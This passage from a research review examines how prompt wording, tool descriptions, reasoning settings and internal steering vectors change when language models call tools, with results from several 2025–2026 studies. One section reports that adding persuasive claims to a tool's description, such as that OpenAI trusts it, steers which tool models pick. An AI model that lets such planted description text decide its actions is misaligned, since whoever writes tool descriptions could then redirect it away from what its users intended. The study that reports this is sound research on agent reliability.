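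### Whether the extra turn suppresses calls

The change in behaviour could have other explanations. The extra exchange might reduce tool calls whatever the model says in it, or a one-word yes-or-no reply might set a pattern of short, direct answers. A model might also read "Now answer" in the second instruction as a request to reply without a tool. Llama-3.1-8B's result on TruthfulQA cannot separate these explanations from the first one, because the model always said "no" and so left no "yes" verdicts for comparison.

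Yin (2026), in *Redundant Checks Before Action*, found that an irrelevant exchange before a task can stop a model from making an optional check. A model served under the name deepseek-flash had to open a simulated door with the right key, and could inspect a key first. The inspection only repeated information already in the prompt. The model inspected a key in 14 of 48 sessions when the task came first in the conversation, and in none of 48 when the task followed a user message saying that penguins are birds and the reply "Understood." It opened the door in every session.

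The model was not asked for a verdict in that exchange, so a wish to stay consistent with one cannot explain the drop. But the inspections it skipped were redundant by design, whereas a calculator can supply an answer that the model would otherwise get wrong. The study also used only one model and one family of Chinese prompts. It shows that an extra exchange can make a model skip optional calls, but not how often the model would skip useful ones.

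Writing about a tool before using it can also keep a model from making a valid call. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) told six models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 83.1% to 47.9%. Both models wrote that they would call a tool but failed to produce a valid call, so their call rates fell to almost zero.

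However, suppression cannot explain all of Cheng and colleagues' results. Qwen3-4B changed its decision on 1,182 arithmetic problems but had called the calculator on only 734 under the ordinary prompt. Even if it dropped all 734 calls, the other 448 changes must have been new calls. Llama-3.2-3B must likewise have added at least 59 searches on TruthfulQA.

Consistency doesn't explain all the results either. Qwen3-4B contradicted its own verdict on 297 (36.35%) of the TruthfulQA questions, even though the verdict was in its context, but on only 3.85% of the arithmetic problems. How closely it follows a verdict seems to depend on the task or the tool.

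### What a stated answer does by itself

Two experiments on other kinds of question isolate the effect of a model's earlier answer by keeping the extra turn and changing only what it contains. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then let it change its answer, usually after advice from a fictitious second model. The first answer was visible to the model in some runs and replaced with "xx" in others. The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first one was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden.

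The conversation had the same number of turns in both conditions, so the difference came from the visible answer. The effect disappeared when the researchers told the model that the first answer came from another model, and the change rates were 33.2% with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden. This supports the idea that models stick to what appear to be their own statements.

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) made an even smaller change, of one token. Armstrong put either "Yes" or "No" in the model's first turn, as its answer to a question such as whether chess is a sport, and then asked a different yes-or-no question on the same topic. The change affected the next answer in all 22 models tested, but often made the model less likely to repeat its earlier answer. An earlier "Yes" made a later "Yes" more likely for 19% of question pairs in Llama-3.1-8B, 45% in Qwen3-8B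 and 52% in Qwen3-4B.

Some of those reversals may be sensible, since someone who calls chess a sport might be less inclined to call it mainly a hobby. Others are harder to justify. With one later version of Qwen3-4B, replacing a system prompt that cast the model as a survey respondent with an ordinary assistant prompt raised the share of positive effects from 12% to 81%. A stated answer therefore influences what follows, but models do not always stay consistent with it. Neither experiment measured tool calls.

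### A control for the ask-first experiment

The missing control combines these designs. An experimenter would run every question with a tool available after several different exchanges, and would insert the verdicts instead of letting the model choose them. Each question would then get both a "yes" and a "no", whatever the model would have said. The two explanations predict different results:

| Exchange before the task | If the model follows its stated verdict | If any extra turn suppresses calls |
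|---|---|---|
| None | ordinary call rate | ordinary call rate |
| Unrelated yes-or-no question | about the same | lower |
| Question about need, reply masked as "xx" | about the same | lower |
| Question about need, inserted "yes" | higher | lower |
| Question about need, inserted "no" | lower | lower by the same amount |

The last two rows differ by only one word, so comparing them measures the effect of the verdict. Comparing the masked row with the first measures the effect of raising the subject of tools in an extra turn. If both effects are present, an inserted "no" would reduce calls more than an inserted "yes" does. An exchange like the one about penguins would show whether the yes-or-no form matters. Every row should end with the same instruction so that "Now answer" cannot cause the differences.

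Sun and colleagues ran the closest experiment to this test so far. They began the model's response with a sentence stating either that it could manage without a tool or that it needed one. A probe chose the sentence for each question, and the researchers adjusted the probe to choose the no-tool sentence more or less often. The Qwen models' tool calls rose and fell with the number of sentences stating that a tool was needed, while the Llama models followed the sentences only partly. This is evidence that a written verdict can guide the action in some models. But the sentence was part of the same response as any tool call, so it may work differently from a verdict given in an earlier turn.

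An inserted verdict may conflict with the one the model would have given, and the model might treat it differently from a verdict it produced itself. The experimenter could check this by separately analyzing the questions on which the inserted verdict matches the model's own.

### How far the results extend

All four models in the ask-first experiment are small. Cheng and colleagues repeated their probing work on Llama-3.1-70B but not this experiment, so it is unknown whether much larger models change their behaviour as much when asked first. The experiment also used only one form of the question, which asked whether a tool was "necessary". A model might say no to that and still agree that a tool would help, so the wording could partly explain why Llama-3.1-8B always answered "no". If models do follow their verdicts, a less demanding question, such as whether a tool would help, could produce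 more "yes" replies and therefore more tool calls.

The researchers recorded the ordinary calls with greedy decoding, in which the model always emits its most likely token. This prevents random variation from causing flips, but it also hides how much the probability of a call changed. Cheng and colleagues calculated this probability for the ordinary prompt. Repeating the calculation after the verdict would show whether asking first reversed firm decisions or only close ones.

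## Five wordings of the same task with a tool available

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, showed Qwen3-8B a molecule written as `C=CC1=C(C=CC(=C1)Br)Br` and asked how many heavy atoms (atoms other than hydrogen) it contains. The model had four answer options and could call a program that counts heavy atoms. Under four wordings of the question, it called the program and chose the correct answer, ten. Under the fifth, which showed the molecule before the question, it tried to count the atoms in prose, used up its token allowance without calling the program and ended with a wrong answer. When the researchers included the program's output in the prompt, the model answered correctly under all five wordings.

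None of the wordings mentions tools or asks the model whether it needs help. The study records calls and collects no self-reports, so its results concern only the effect of rewording the task. The five molecule prompts differ in the order of their parts and in how they ask for the answer:

| Wording | Shown first | Closing instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | question | "Answer with the letter of the correct option only." |
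| 2 | molecule | "Reply with a single letter." |
| 3 | molecule | "Respond with only the option letter." |
| 4 | question | "The answer is one of A, B, C, D. Give the letter." |
| 5 | question | "Output just the letter of the best candidate." |

The five wordings differ more than the formats Sclar and colleagues count as equivalent, which vary in spacing and punctuation. Still, most people would treat all five as the same request.

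The main experiments used six open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and five kinds of task: 504 questions about molecules, 504 about graphs (networks of connected points), 361 about written music, 500 about financial tables and 336 mathematics problems. The researchers also varied the notation, for example by giving a molecule's chemical name instead of the string above. Every prompt began with a description of the tools. To use one, the model wrote a line such as `CALL heavy_atom_count()`. It could make up to six calls and, on molecule questions, write up to 256 tokens.

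### Separating the tool's output from the call

Giving a model tools changes several things at once. The prompt becomes longer, the model writes text before answering, it has to decide whether to make a call, and it may receive new information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore ran the same questions and wordings under conditions that differ in only some of these respects:

- *Immediate answer*: the prompt ends with "ANSWER:" and the model fills in the answer at once, without tools.
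- *Reasoning*: the model may write freely before its answer, but has no tools.
- *Tools*: the model can call working programs.
- *Constant tools*: the model can make the same calls, but every program returns "no information".
- *Supplied report*: the prompt includes the line that the right program would have returned. The model has no tools and answers at once. "Report" here means the program's output, not a model's statement about its needs.

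The supplied report is the most useful control because it gives the model the same information under every wording without requiring a tool call. If a model does well with the report but its results vary when it has to call the tool, that is probably because it does not always get the tool's output.

On molecule questions, average accuracy across the six models ranged from 0.46 to 0.57 with reasoning alone, from 0.75 to 1.00 with tools, and from 0.98 to 1.00 with the report supplied. Accuracy with constant tools was only 0.33 to 0.51, so the gain came from the programs' output and not from the extra steps. The models therefore needed help on about half of these questions or more, since some of their correct unaided answers must have been lucky guesses among four options. They also used the help almost perfectly once they had it, so skipping a call had little benefit beyond reducing time and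 cost.

### How far a comparison between two models moves

The researchers' main interest was whether a benchmark would rank models in the same order under every wording. For models *a* and *b*, they took the difference in accuracy under each wording *w* and then the range of that difference, which they call the wording spread:

$$D_{ab}(w) = \text{acc}_a(w) - \text{acc}_b(w)$$

$$S_{ab} = \max_w D_{ab}(w) - \min_w D_{ab}(w)$$

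A pair's spread is the range of the differences between its two models across the five wordings. On molecule questions with tools, the median spread was 0.17. A pair has this spread if, for example, one model leads the other by 0.06 under one wording and trails it by 0.11 under another, with the other three differences in between. With the report supplied, the median was 0.02.

Tools widened many of the spreads compared with reasoning alone. Before running the experiments, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had predicted that tools would halve the spread for every pair, a natural expectation when a program returns the same answer every time.

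High accuracy does not explain why results stayed stable when the models were given the report. The models were almost always right with it, which left little room for variation, so the researchers replaced 27% of the molecule reports and 20% of the graph reports with wrong ones. Accuracy fell by up to 0.26, but none of the 105 comparisons had a wider spread than with immediate answers. Results also stayed stable when three of the models saw the report and reasoned before answering.

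Some of the differences between wordings could have been noise, because the software does not always give identical results when a run is repeated. In a repeat run of Qwen3-8B on the molecule questions with tools, 3.8% of its answers changed, but no spread changed by more than 0.012.

### From call rate to accuracy

Call rates connect the wording to the spread. Let $c$ be the call rate under a given wording, $a^1$ the accuracy on questions where the model made a call, and $a^0$ its accuracy on the rest. Overall accuracy is then

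$$\text{acc} = a^0 + c\,(a^1 - a^0)$$

Suppose a model is right 98% of the time when it makes a call and 50% of the time when it does not. If one wording produces a call rate of 0.95 and another a call rate of 0.60, its accuracy is

$$0.50 + 0.95 \times 0.48 = 0.956$$

$$0.50 + 0.60 \times 0.48 = 0.788$$

The model's accuracy drops 17 points between the two wordings, although it is no worse at the task or at using the tool. Another model with an accuracy of 0.90 under both wordings would rank below it under one and above it under the other.

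This equation holds for any set of results and does not estimate the effect of a call. The two accuracies come from different questions. If the model skips the tool mainly on easy questions, calling it on those questions would help little, and raising the call rate from 0.60 to 0.95 would not raise accuracy to 0.956. Extra calls would help more than the equation would give if the model skips the tool mainly on questions it does badly on. The supplied report is better evidence of how much the information helps because it covers the same questions under every wording.

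Wording can also affect how well a model uses a tool's output. *MemToC* (2026) tests what models do when a tool contradicts what they remember. Its prompt includes a sentence saying that the tool cannot be called again. Removing that sentence made the model follow a correct tool 9.3 percentage points less often, although the sentence contains no information about the tool's reliability.

To separate such effects from changes in the call rate, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared each wording with the pooled results from all five, marked here with an asterisk. They calculated the part of the change in accuracy that goes with the call rate:

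$$C_w = (c_w - c_*) \cdot \frac{(a^1_w - a^0_w) + (a^1_* - a^0_*)}{2}$$

The rest of the change comes from the two accuracies. In the invented example, suppose the wording with fewer calls also lowers accuracy after a call from 0.98 to 0.90. Overall accuracy under that wording is then 0.74, which is 0.216 lower than under the other wording. Relative to the better wording, the lower call rate accounts for 0.35 × (0.40 + 0.48)/2 = 0.154 of the loss, and poorer use of the tool accounts for the remaining 0.062.

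The researchers then measured how much of the variation in each pair's accuracy difference was associated with this call-rate component. The last column of the table gives that share, where 1 would mean all of the variation. The other results compare using tools with reasoning alone, and each comparison covers one pair of models on one notation.

| Task | What the tools return | Median change in spread | Comparisons with a clearly wider spread | Share that goes with call rates |
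|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | the answer | +0.12 | 37 of 60 | 0.94 |
| Graphs | the answer | +0.03 | 12 of 45 | 0.75 |
| Music | the answer to some questions | +0.06 | 17 of 45 | 0.57 |
| Tables | values to combine | +0.08 | 15 of 45 | 0.06 |
| Mathematics | results of single steps | +0.04 | 5 of 15 | 0.07 |

The counts are rough because many comparisons share a model and all comparisons within a task share questions. On graphs, every pair with a clearly wider spread included Llama-3.1-8B, and in mathematics every such pair included Qwen3-30B-A3B. The researchers also treat the counts as exploratory because they could not show that their statistical test keeps its error rate when two conditions differ in accuracy.

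Call rates explain the molecule results well because models that called the tool on those tasks were right at least 97% of the time under every wording. They explain almost none of the variation in tables and mathematics, where a model still has to choose the right values, combine them and stop. Constant tools, which return nothing useful, widened the spread between wordings in 32 of the 45 table comparisons, more than working tools did. With constant tools, four of the models kept making calls until they reached the limit of six in 17% to 68% of table episodes. An evaluator therefore can't tell from an unstable score alone whether a model failed to call a tool or failed to stop calling it.

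A steady call rate can hide changes on individual questions. The call rate of Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model on graph items varied by only 0.06 across the five wordings, yet its decision whether to call the tool changed on 38% of those items. The changes mostly cancelled out, as flips between two self-assessment prompts can. Llama-3.1-8B's decision changed on 85% of graph items. These percentages count an item if the decision differed between any two of the five wordings, so they are not flip rates between a single pair of prompts.

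Switching between calling and not calling the tool affected correctness most where the tool supplied the answer. For the four models whose call rates in molecules varied by more than 0.1, correctness changed 58% to 63% of the time on items where the wording changed the decision to call, compared with 0.5% to 28% of the time on other items.

### Reversals in the order of models

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski counted a reversal when one model led another by more than 0.05 under one wording and trailed it by more than 0.05 under another. With tools, 4 of the 15 model pairs reversed in molecules, 4 in music and 2 in mathematics. No pairs reversed in any task with immediate answers or with reasoning alone.

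These reversals would usually matter little to someone choosing a model. Picking the best model under one wording and using it under the other four lowered accuracy by an average of 0.03 on the music questions and less than 0.01 on the other tasks. The reversals matter more for claims that one model uses tools better than another, since on the music questions only 76% of model pairs had the same order under a single wording as under the average of all five.

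Other studies have found similar changes in rank. Of the models tested in *MemToC*, Qwen2.5-7B kept its own answer over a tool's most often under one wording and least often under another. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) measured how much 29 models gained from writing out their reasoning without tools. Rewording the request for a bare answer reversed the order of 13.2% of model pairs on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The same rewording reversed only 1.3% when the experimenters forced a bare answer instead of requesting one. Forcing the answer has a similar effect to supplying the report, since both remove a choice that would otherwise vary with the wording.

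The size of the spread depends on the wordings chosen. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski wrote five more for three of the models. With all ten wordings, the typical molecule spread with tools was 2.88 times as large as with the original five, compared with 1.12 times for immediate answers. A spread of 0.17 is therefore neither an upper limit nor a reliable estimate for new wordings. When the researchers allowed for chance in the choice of wordings as well as questions, only 6 of the 37 wider molecule spreads remained clearly wider.

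### Instructions about the form of the answer

The largest effect was in Qwen2.5-72B, a model outside the main six. It called a tool in at most 3% of episodes under wording 3, "Respond with only the option letter", and in at least 61% under each of the other four. As a result, its molecule spreads were 0.34 to 0.48 wider with tools than with immediate answers. When the researchers replaced the closing instructions with one sentence common to all five wordings, the model called a tool in every episode.

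The model may have applied "respond with only" to everything it wrote, including a line that calls a tool. If so, it was following a formatting rule, and the missing calls are not evidence that it rated itself able to answer alone. But this explanation is incomplete, because "Output just the letter of the best candidate" is about as strict and did not have the same effect. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) found that small changes elsewhere in a request, such as a different verb, can also switch a call to a text reply.

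Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern on graphs, with a call rate close to 100% for one wording and below a third for another. When the wordings shared a closing sentence, the range of its call rate fell from 0.69 to 0.09. Phi-4's range fell only from 0.34 to 0.31, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 0.10 to 0.21.

No wording was worst for every model. On the multiple-choice tasks, wording 3 lowered call rates most overall, presumably because a few models reacted strongly to it. But when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ranked the five wordings by call rate for each of the six main models, the rankings barely agreed. Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings, was at most 0.13. An evaluator therefore could not fix the problem by dropping one wording.

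Qwen3-8B called the programs a third less often when the prompt gave a molecule's chemical name instead of its string notation. The programs worked equally well in both cases, because they read a standard version of the molecule regardless of what the prompt showed.

### What made the calls steadier

The researchers tried several other changes on the molecule questions. The table shows the range of each model's call rate across the five wordings, with its average call rate in brackets. It also shows the number of comparisons in which the spread was clearly wider than for immediate answers.

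| Change | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-4 | Qwen3-8B | Wider spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 (0.89) | 0.27 (0.50) | 0.43 (0.84) | 10 of 12 |
| Four times the token allowance | not tested | 0.25 (0.53) | 0.41 (0.85) | 4 of 4 |
| Common closing sentence | 0.08 (0.95) | 0.21 (0.68) | 0.35 (0.83) | 7 of 12 |
| Harness refuses one answer without a call | 0.21 (0.91) | 0.14 (0.77) | 0.01 (0.99) | 1 of 12 |
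| Half of the tool outputs wrong | 0.23 (0.89) | 0.25 (0.49) | 0.42 (0.84) | 0 of 12 |
| Alternative tool description A | 0.00 (1.00) | 0.06 (0.94) | 0.07 (0.97) | 0 of 12 |
| Alternative tool description B | 0.11 (0.98) | 0.30 (0.64) | 0.34 (0.88) | 9 of 12 |

The larger token allowance makes it possible to check whether Qwen3-8B failed to call the program on the heavy-atom question because it ran out of tokens. Running out of tokens was not the main reason for missed calls by Qwen3-8B or Phi-4. Almost no episodes ended early with the larger allowance, but both models' call rates still varied nearly as much across the wordings.

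When a model answered without calling the tool, the harness rejected the answer, but only once. Qwen3-8B almost always called the tool after the rejection, while the other two models often answered without a call again.

The row with wrong outputs shows why stable accuracy is not evidence of stable calling. The models' call rates varied as much as before, but none of the comparisons had a clearly wider spread in accuracy. The equation for accuracy explains why. In the invented example, if half of the tool outputs are wrong and the model follows them, its accuracy after a call falls from 0.98 to about 0.49. Its accuracy without a call is 0.50, so the call rate barely affects overall accuracy. An evaluator who measured only accuracy would miss the variation in calls, which is one reason the researchers recommend publishing call rates beside accuracy.

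Changing the tool description had the largest effect. With description A, Phi-4's average call rate on the same molecule questions rose from 0.50 to 0.94, and each of the three models called the tool at nearly the same rate under every wording. With description B, most of the variation remained. When the researchers moved the original description into the system message, which normally holds a developer's standing instructions, Qwen3-8B called a tool in every molecule episode, but for Llama-3.1-8B the gap between the highest and lowest call rates grew from 0.22 to 0.52.

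The models called the tool more consistently, but they did not get better at judging when they needed it. Calling it every time works well on the molecule questions because the program always returns the answer, but it would have produced thousands of unnecessary calculator calls on the arithmetic problems that Cheng and colleagues used.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that instructions such as "If in doubt, use [tool]" make Claude Opus 4.6 call tools too often. It recommends stating when to use a tool, such as when it would improve the model's understanding of the problem. The number of tool descriptions can also matter. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a test of models that operate a computer, normally shows a model only a selection of the tools. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro did worse when given all 158 descriptions for each task, and the paper attributes this to a marked fall in the model's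 tendency to use tools.

Descriptions have an even larger effect on which tool a model uses when several can do the job. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, offered models two identical tools and edited the description of one. The edits included a claim that the tool was the most effective for its purpose, a usage example and a statement that OpenAI trusted it. With all the edits combined, GPT-4.1 used the edited tool correctly on 75.6% of queries and the original on 6.2%, a ratio of about 12 to 1. For Qwen2.5-7B the ratio was about 11 to 1. *BiasBusters* found that some models also favour whichever equivalent tool comes earlier in the prompt. In the experiment by Faghih and colleagues, the edits moved GPT-4.1's calls from one tool to the other without producing more correct calls overall. It used at least one tool correctly on 80.6% of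 queries with the edits and 81.0% when both descriptions were the same. Every query required a tool, so the experiment did not test whether models can judge when they need one, and a model this easy to influence could still judge that correctly.

### Native tool calls

In the main experiments, the models had to write their tool calls as plain text. Many models also have a native interface, a format for tool calls that they learned in training. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski declared the same programs through this interface for three models and compared the range of each model's call rate across the five wordings.

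| Task | Llama-3.1-8B: text | Llama-3.1-8B: native | Mistral 24B: text | Mistral 24B: native | Qwen3-8B: text | Qwen3-8B: native |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Graphs | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Music | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Tables | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Mathematics | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.60 |

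On molecules, all three models called a tool in every episode, and none of their spreads was clearly wider than with immediate answers. A native call is separate from the reply's text, so an instruction to give only a letter may no longer seem to forbid it. The researchers did not test that explanation, and the native interface also changes other things, including how it presents the tool's description to the model.

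The native interface made call rates vary more across wordings in two cases. Qwen3-8B's call rate in mathematics ranged from 0.24 to 0.84, although it had varied by only 0.09 with plain-text calls. Mistral's call rate in tables ranged from 0.28 to 0.90, but its average accuracy there rose from 0.46 to 0.63, so an interface can improve average performance while making calling less consistent.

The value of a tool call is less clear in these tasks than in the molecule questions. Qwen3-8B solved 82% of the mathematics problems by reasoning alone, and a calculator result is only one step towards an answer. Wording may have more effect when there is no strong reason for or against a call. That would fit the Qwen3-8B result but not the molecule results with plain-text calls, where the tool was clearly useful and the call rate still varied.

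### Model size and reasoning settings

Larger models from the same family were steadier. The researchers compared five Qwen3 models on molecules, graphs and music, using plain-text calls. Those with 14 billion parameters or more called a tool under almost every wording, and their call rates never varied by more than 0.08. The 4-billion-parameter model's rate varied by up to 0.37, and the 8-billion-parameter model's by up to 0.43. But the smallest model was almost perfectly steady on molecules, and the call rates of Qwen2.5-72B, which is larger than all five but from an earlier generation, varied by 0.97 to 0.99. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the results, and differences in training may matter more.

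A model's accuracy can change with the wording even when its tool calling stays steady. Qwen3-30B-A3B's tool calling was among the steadiest in the size comparison, but its accuracy with tools on the mathematics problems varied by 0.36 across the wordings.

The main experiments used greedy decoding, but the differences between wordings do not seem to come only from nearly even decisions. With random sampling, Qwen3-8B's call rate on the molecule questions still had a range of 0.40 across the five wordings, almost the same as before, and the wordings kept the same order. If the wordings had only moved the probability of a call from just below one half to just above it, sampling would have removed most of the difference.

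Reasoning settings can change the call rate more than the wording does. In the main experiments, Qwen3-8B ran with its thinking mode off, so it did not reason at length before replying. With the mode on, its call rate in molecule episodes fell from 84% to 12%, because it usually tried to reason its way to the answer. Anthropic reports the opposite tendency for Claude Sonnet 5, which is less likely to use tools with thinking off. A prompt that produces suitable calls in one mode may therefore need rewriting for the other.

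The controlled results come from open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and nobody has published the same test for the largest commercial models. Developers' guidance suggests that tool use in those models still depends on settings and prompts. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* notes that Claude Fable 5.1 searches less and answers from memory more than its predecessor at low effort, a setting that reduces how much the model thinks. The guide recommends either raising the effort or adding a system instruction that recognising a name is no reason to skip a search.

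## A changed verb and an instruction to call less

The five wordings that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared all asked for the same answer. Users and developers also make small changes that alter the request, such as replacing a verb or adding a sentence that asks for fewer tool calls. A good model should then change its behaviour, so a changed decision is not a fault in itself. It matters more whether the model drops the calls it doesn't need or makes fewer calls regardless of need.

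### One verb and two replies

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a tool for writing files and a series of programming tasks. Two of the prompts were identical except that one began "Save the function body in solve.py" and the other began "Explore the function body in solve.py". They used five execution verbs (add, build, complete, save and write) and five analysis verbs (discuss, explore, inspect, review and study). Qwen3-8B ran with its thinking mode off, so the first token of its reply shows whether it calls the tool.

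The researchers built 500 pairs of prompts for each of seven models from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families, with 4 to 24 billion parameters. Two of the models got customer-support conversations instead of programming tasks. The researchers kept only pairs in which the execution verb led to a call and the analysis verb led to text. The decision flips in every pair by design, so the pairs cannot show how often changing the verb changes the decision. A further test of Qwen3-8B on 300 tasks is more informative because it includes requests with a neutral verb or no verb.

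| Request to Qwen3-8B | Replies that open with a tool call |
|---|---|
| Greeting, unrelated question or empty message | 0% |
| Programming task without a verb | 32.3% |
| Task with a neutral verb, such as "handle" | 86.7% |
| Task with an analysis verb | 0% |
| Task with an execution verb | 100% |
| Task with an execution verb, without the harness's text about tools | 0% |

The extreme figures for the analysis and execution verbs may partly result from the same selection of tasks. The rates are for groups of verbs, so they do not show whether individual verbs such as "save" and "build" differ.

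### From the verb to the call

As Qwen3-8B reads a prompt, each of its 36 layers updates a list of numbers for every token. Gong and colleagues took the last token's list from an execution prompt, as it stood just before layer 24, and copied it into the model's processing of the paired analysis prompt. The model then began its response with a tool call on all 200 pairs set aside for testing, although the written prompt was still a request to discuss or explore the code.

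They averaged the difference between the two lists over the other 300 pairs and called the result the tool-call vector. When they added it to the analysis prompts, the model called the tool every time, and when they subtracted it from the execution prompts, the model never did. With a random vector of the same length, the model called the tool on 18.7% of analysis prompts and still called it on 97.7% of execution prompts, so the direction of the change matters, not just its size.

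The vector also worked outside the programming prompts, though less reliably. In long customer-support conversations with 16 to 43 tools, subtracting it stopped 36.7% of Qwen3-8B's calls, and adding it turned 70.0% of text replies into calls. A random vector changed at most 1.5% of these decisions.

The harness's text makes a call the default for almost any task. The researchers found that the verb matters mostly because an analysis verb such as "discuss" suppresses that default, rather than because "write" encourages a call. The average probability of a call was 0.85 with a neutral verb and 0.004 with an analysis verb. Both probabilities fell almost to zero without the part of the prompt that shows how to format a call, and both exceeded 0.99 when the harness's text contained only that part. The tool's description made the model more responsive to the request. Without it, the probability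 of a call after an analysis verb rose to 0.41.

To find the source of the suppression, the researchers split the output of layers 20 to 23 into 655,360 features. Each feature becomes active on certain kinds of text and moves the model's internal state in a fixed direction. Features that were more active on analysis prompts contributed about twice as much to the difference between the two kinds of prompt as features that were more active on execution prompts. This ratio ranged from 1.3 to 3.3 across all seven models.

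Two interventions support a causal reading of this result:

- **Disabling features.** The researchers switched off five features that suppressed calls. Calls on analysis prompts rose from 3.0% to 25.5%, compared with 2.5% when they switched off randomly chosen suppressing features from the same layers. The prompt stayed the same and they added nothing to the model's state. But this closed only 9% of the internal gap between the two kinds of prompt, so most of the suppression must come from other features.
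- **Swapping and restoring.** They replaced the output of the feed-forward blocks in these layers on analysis prompts with the output from execution prompts, which raised calls from 3% to 95%. Restoring only the original position along the tool-call vector brought calls down to 0%. Restoring everything except that position left them at 99.5%.

The opposite swap fits the suppression account less well. Under that account, the swap should have suppressed calls on execution prompts, but the model still called the tool on 93% of them.

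### When a different decision is correct

The main objection to treating this as a wording effect is that changing the verb between "save" and "discuss" also changes whether the model needs the tool. A user who asks the model to save a function wants a file, which the model cannot create without the tool, while a user who asks it to discuss the function wants text. A model that calls the tool only for "save" may therefore be right in both cases. Gong and colleagues did not grade whether the calls were appropriate.

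One of the paper's own controls strengthens the objection. With the file-writing tool, Qwen3-8B made a call on 100% of "Write" requests and 4% of "Review" requests. With a tool for submitting reviews, it made a call on 34% of "Write" requests and 100% of "Review" requests. The effect of a verb depends on what the available tool can do, as it should. The review tool calls on "Write" requests look like mistakes, since submitting a review does not write code.

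So the experiment is poor evidence that arbitrary wording changes a model's decisions, but better evidence about how the model decides. Qwen3-8B's choice is largely settled by the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so it does not depend on a written judgement of what the model can do alone. The choice also starts from a default that the harness's text creates. This may partly explain why a new tool description changed call rates so much in the experiments with five wordings.

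A test with synonyms would separate the effect of wording from the effect of meaning. An experimenter could replace "write" with "compose" or "draft", have people confirm that the requests are equivalent, and keep every pair, not only those where the model's decision changes. Any changes beyond the usual variation between runs would then count as instability. Using the tool-call vector would make the test more sensitive, because the experimenter could measure how far each synonym moves the model's state towards a call even when the decision stays the same.

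### Telling models to use tools sparingly

Sun and colleagues kept the tasks fixed and changed the instructions about tools. Their benchmark, When2Tool, has 18 environments, each with its own tools and tasks at three levels of difficulty. The tasks test calculation (from 20 + 20 to products of twelve-digit numbers), knowledge (from the year of the first moon landing to the date of an invented treaty) or the ability to follow a procedure (from `print(2+3)` to a program with dozens of steps). Without tools, the six models they tested solved an average of 69.4% of the easy tasks, 54.4% of the medium ones and 15.5% of the hard ones.

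A task's difficulty is only a rough guide to whether a model needs tools. Without them, Qwen3-32B solved 83% of the easy tasks but Qwen3-1.7B solved only 37%, so most of the smaller model's calls on easy tasks may have been necessary.

In the main test, each model had 2,250 tasks that did not require a chain of dependent calls. Under a default prompt with no instruction about when to use tools, each model made between about 2,100 and 4,400 calls. Telling them to use tools "only if necessary" lowered the average by only 0.06 calls per task, and Qwen3-14B's total fell from 2,211 to 2,175. A stronger prompt described tools as expensive and told the models to use them sparingly. Sun and colleagues also combined this prompt with their instruction to reason about need before acting. They give the changes from the default prompt by difficulty for three models. The figures count calls per task, not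 the share of tasks with a call, and changes in accuracy are in percentage points.

| Model and difficulty | Sparing use: calls | Sparing use: accuracy | With reasoning first: calls | With reasoning first: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, easy | −0.84 | −14.5 | −0.86 | −14.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, medium | −0.86 | −20.7 | −0.90 | −22.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, hard | −0.48 | −20.3 | −0.35 | −13.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, easy | −0.59 | −8.8 | −0.67 | −4.4 |
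| Qwen3-14B, medium | −0.53 | −12.9 | −0.62 | −10.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, hard | −0.47 | −27.3 | −0.28 | −9.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, easy | −0.51 | +1.6 | −1.98 | −4.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, medium | −0.41 | +2.0 | −1.87 | −18.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, hard | −0.34 | −0.2 | −1.99 | −63.3 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that prompting cuts necessary and unnecessary calls indiscriminately. They base this on the accuracy lost for each call removed per task. With the sparing-use prompt, that loss averaged 11.3 points on easy tasks and 31.5 on hard ones.

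This measure cannot settle the question alone. A call on a hard task usually helps more, so dropping it lowers accuracy more, even if the model chooses carefully which calls to drop. The sparing-use prompt lowered overall accuracy by 16 to 19 points for the three smaller Qwen models, but by less than one point for Qwen3-32B, and accuracy rose slightly for both Llama models. Qwen3-32B seems to have reduced its calls selectively, making 0.38 fewer per easy task and only about 0.08 fewer per hard task.

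Reasoning first helped Qwen3-14B choose better when to call a tool. With the sparing-use prompt, it made 1,020 calls and got 77.3% of the tasks right. When it also reasoned first, it made 1,034 calls and got 85.5% right. It dropped more calls on easy tasks and fewer on hard ones, as expected if it was choosing better. Some of the extra accuracy may instead have come from written reasoning helping the model solve tasks without a tool. Without the request for sparing use, reasoning first reduced calls by 28% from the default and accuracy by only 1.7 points.

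Reasoning before calling a tool stopped Llama-3.3-70B from producing valid calls, so its large losses do not show that it misjudged which tasks needed a tool.

### Willingness and discrimination

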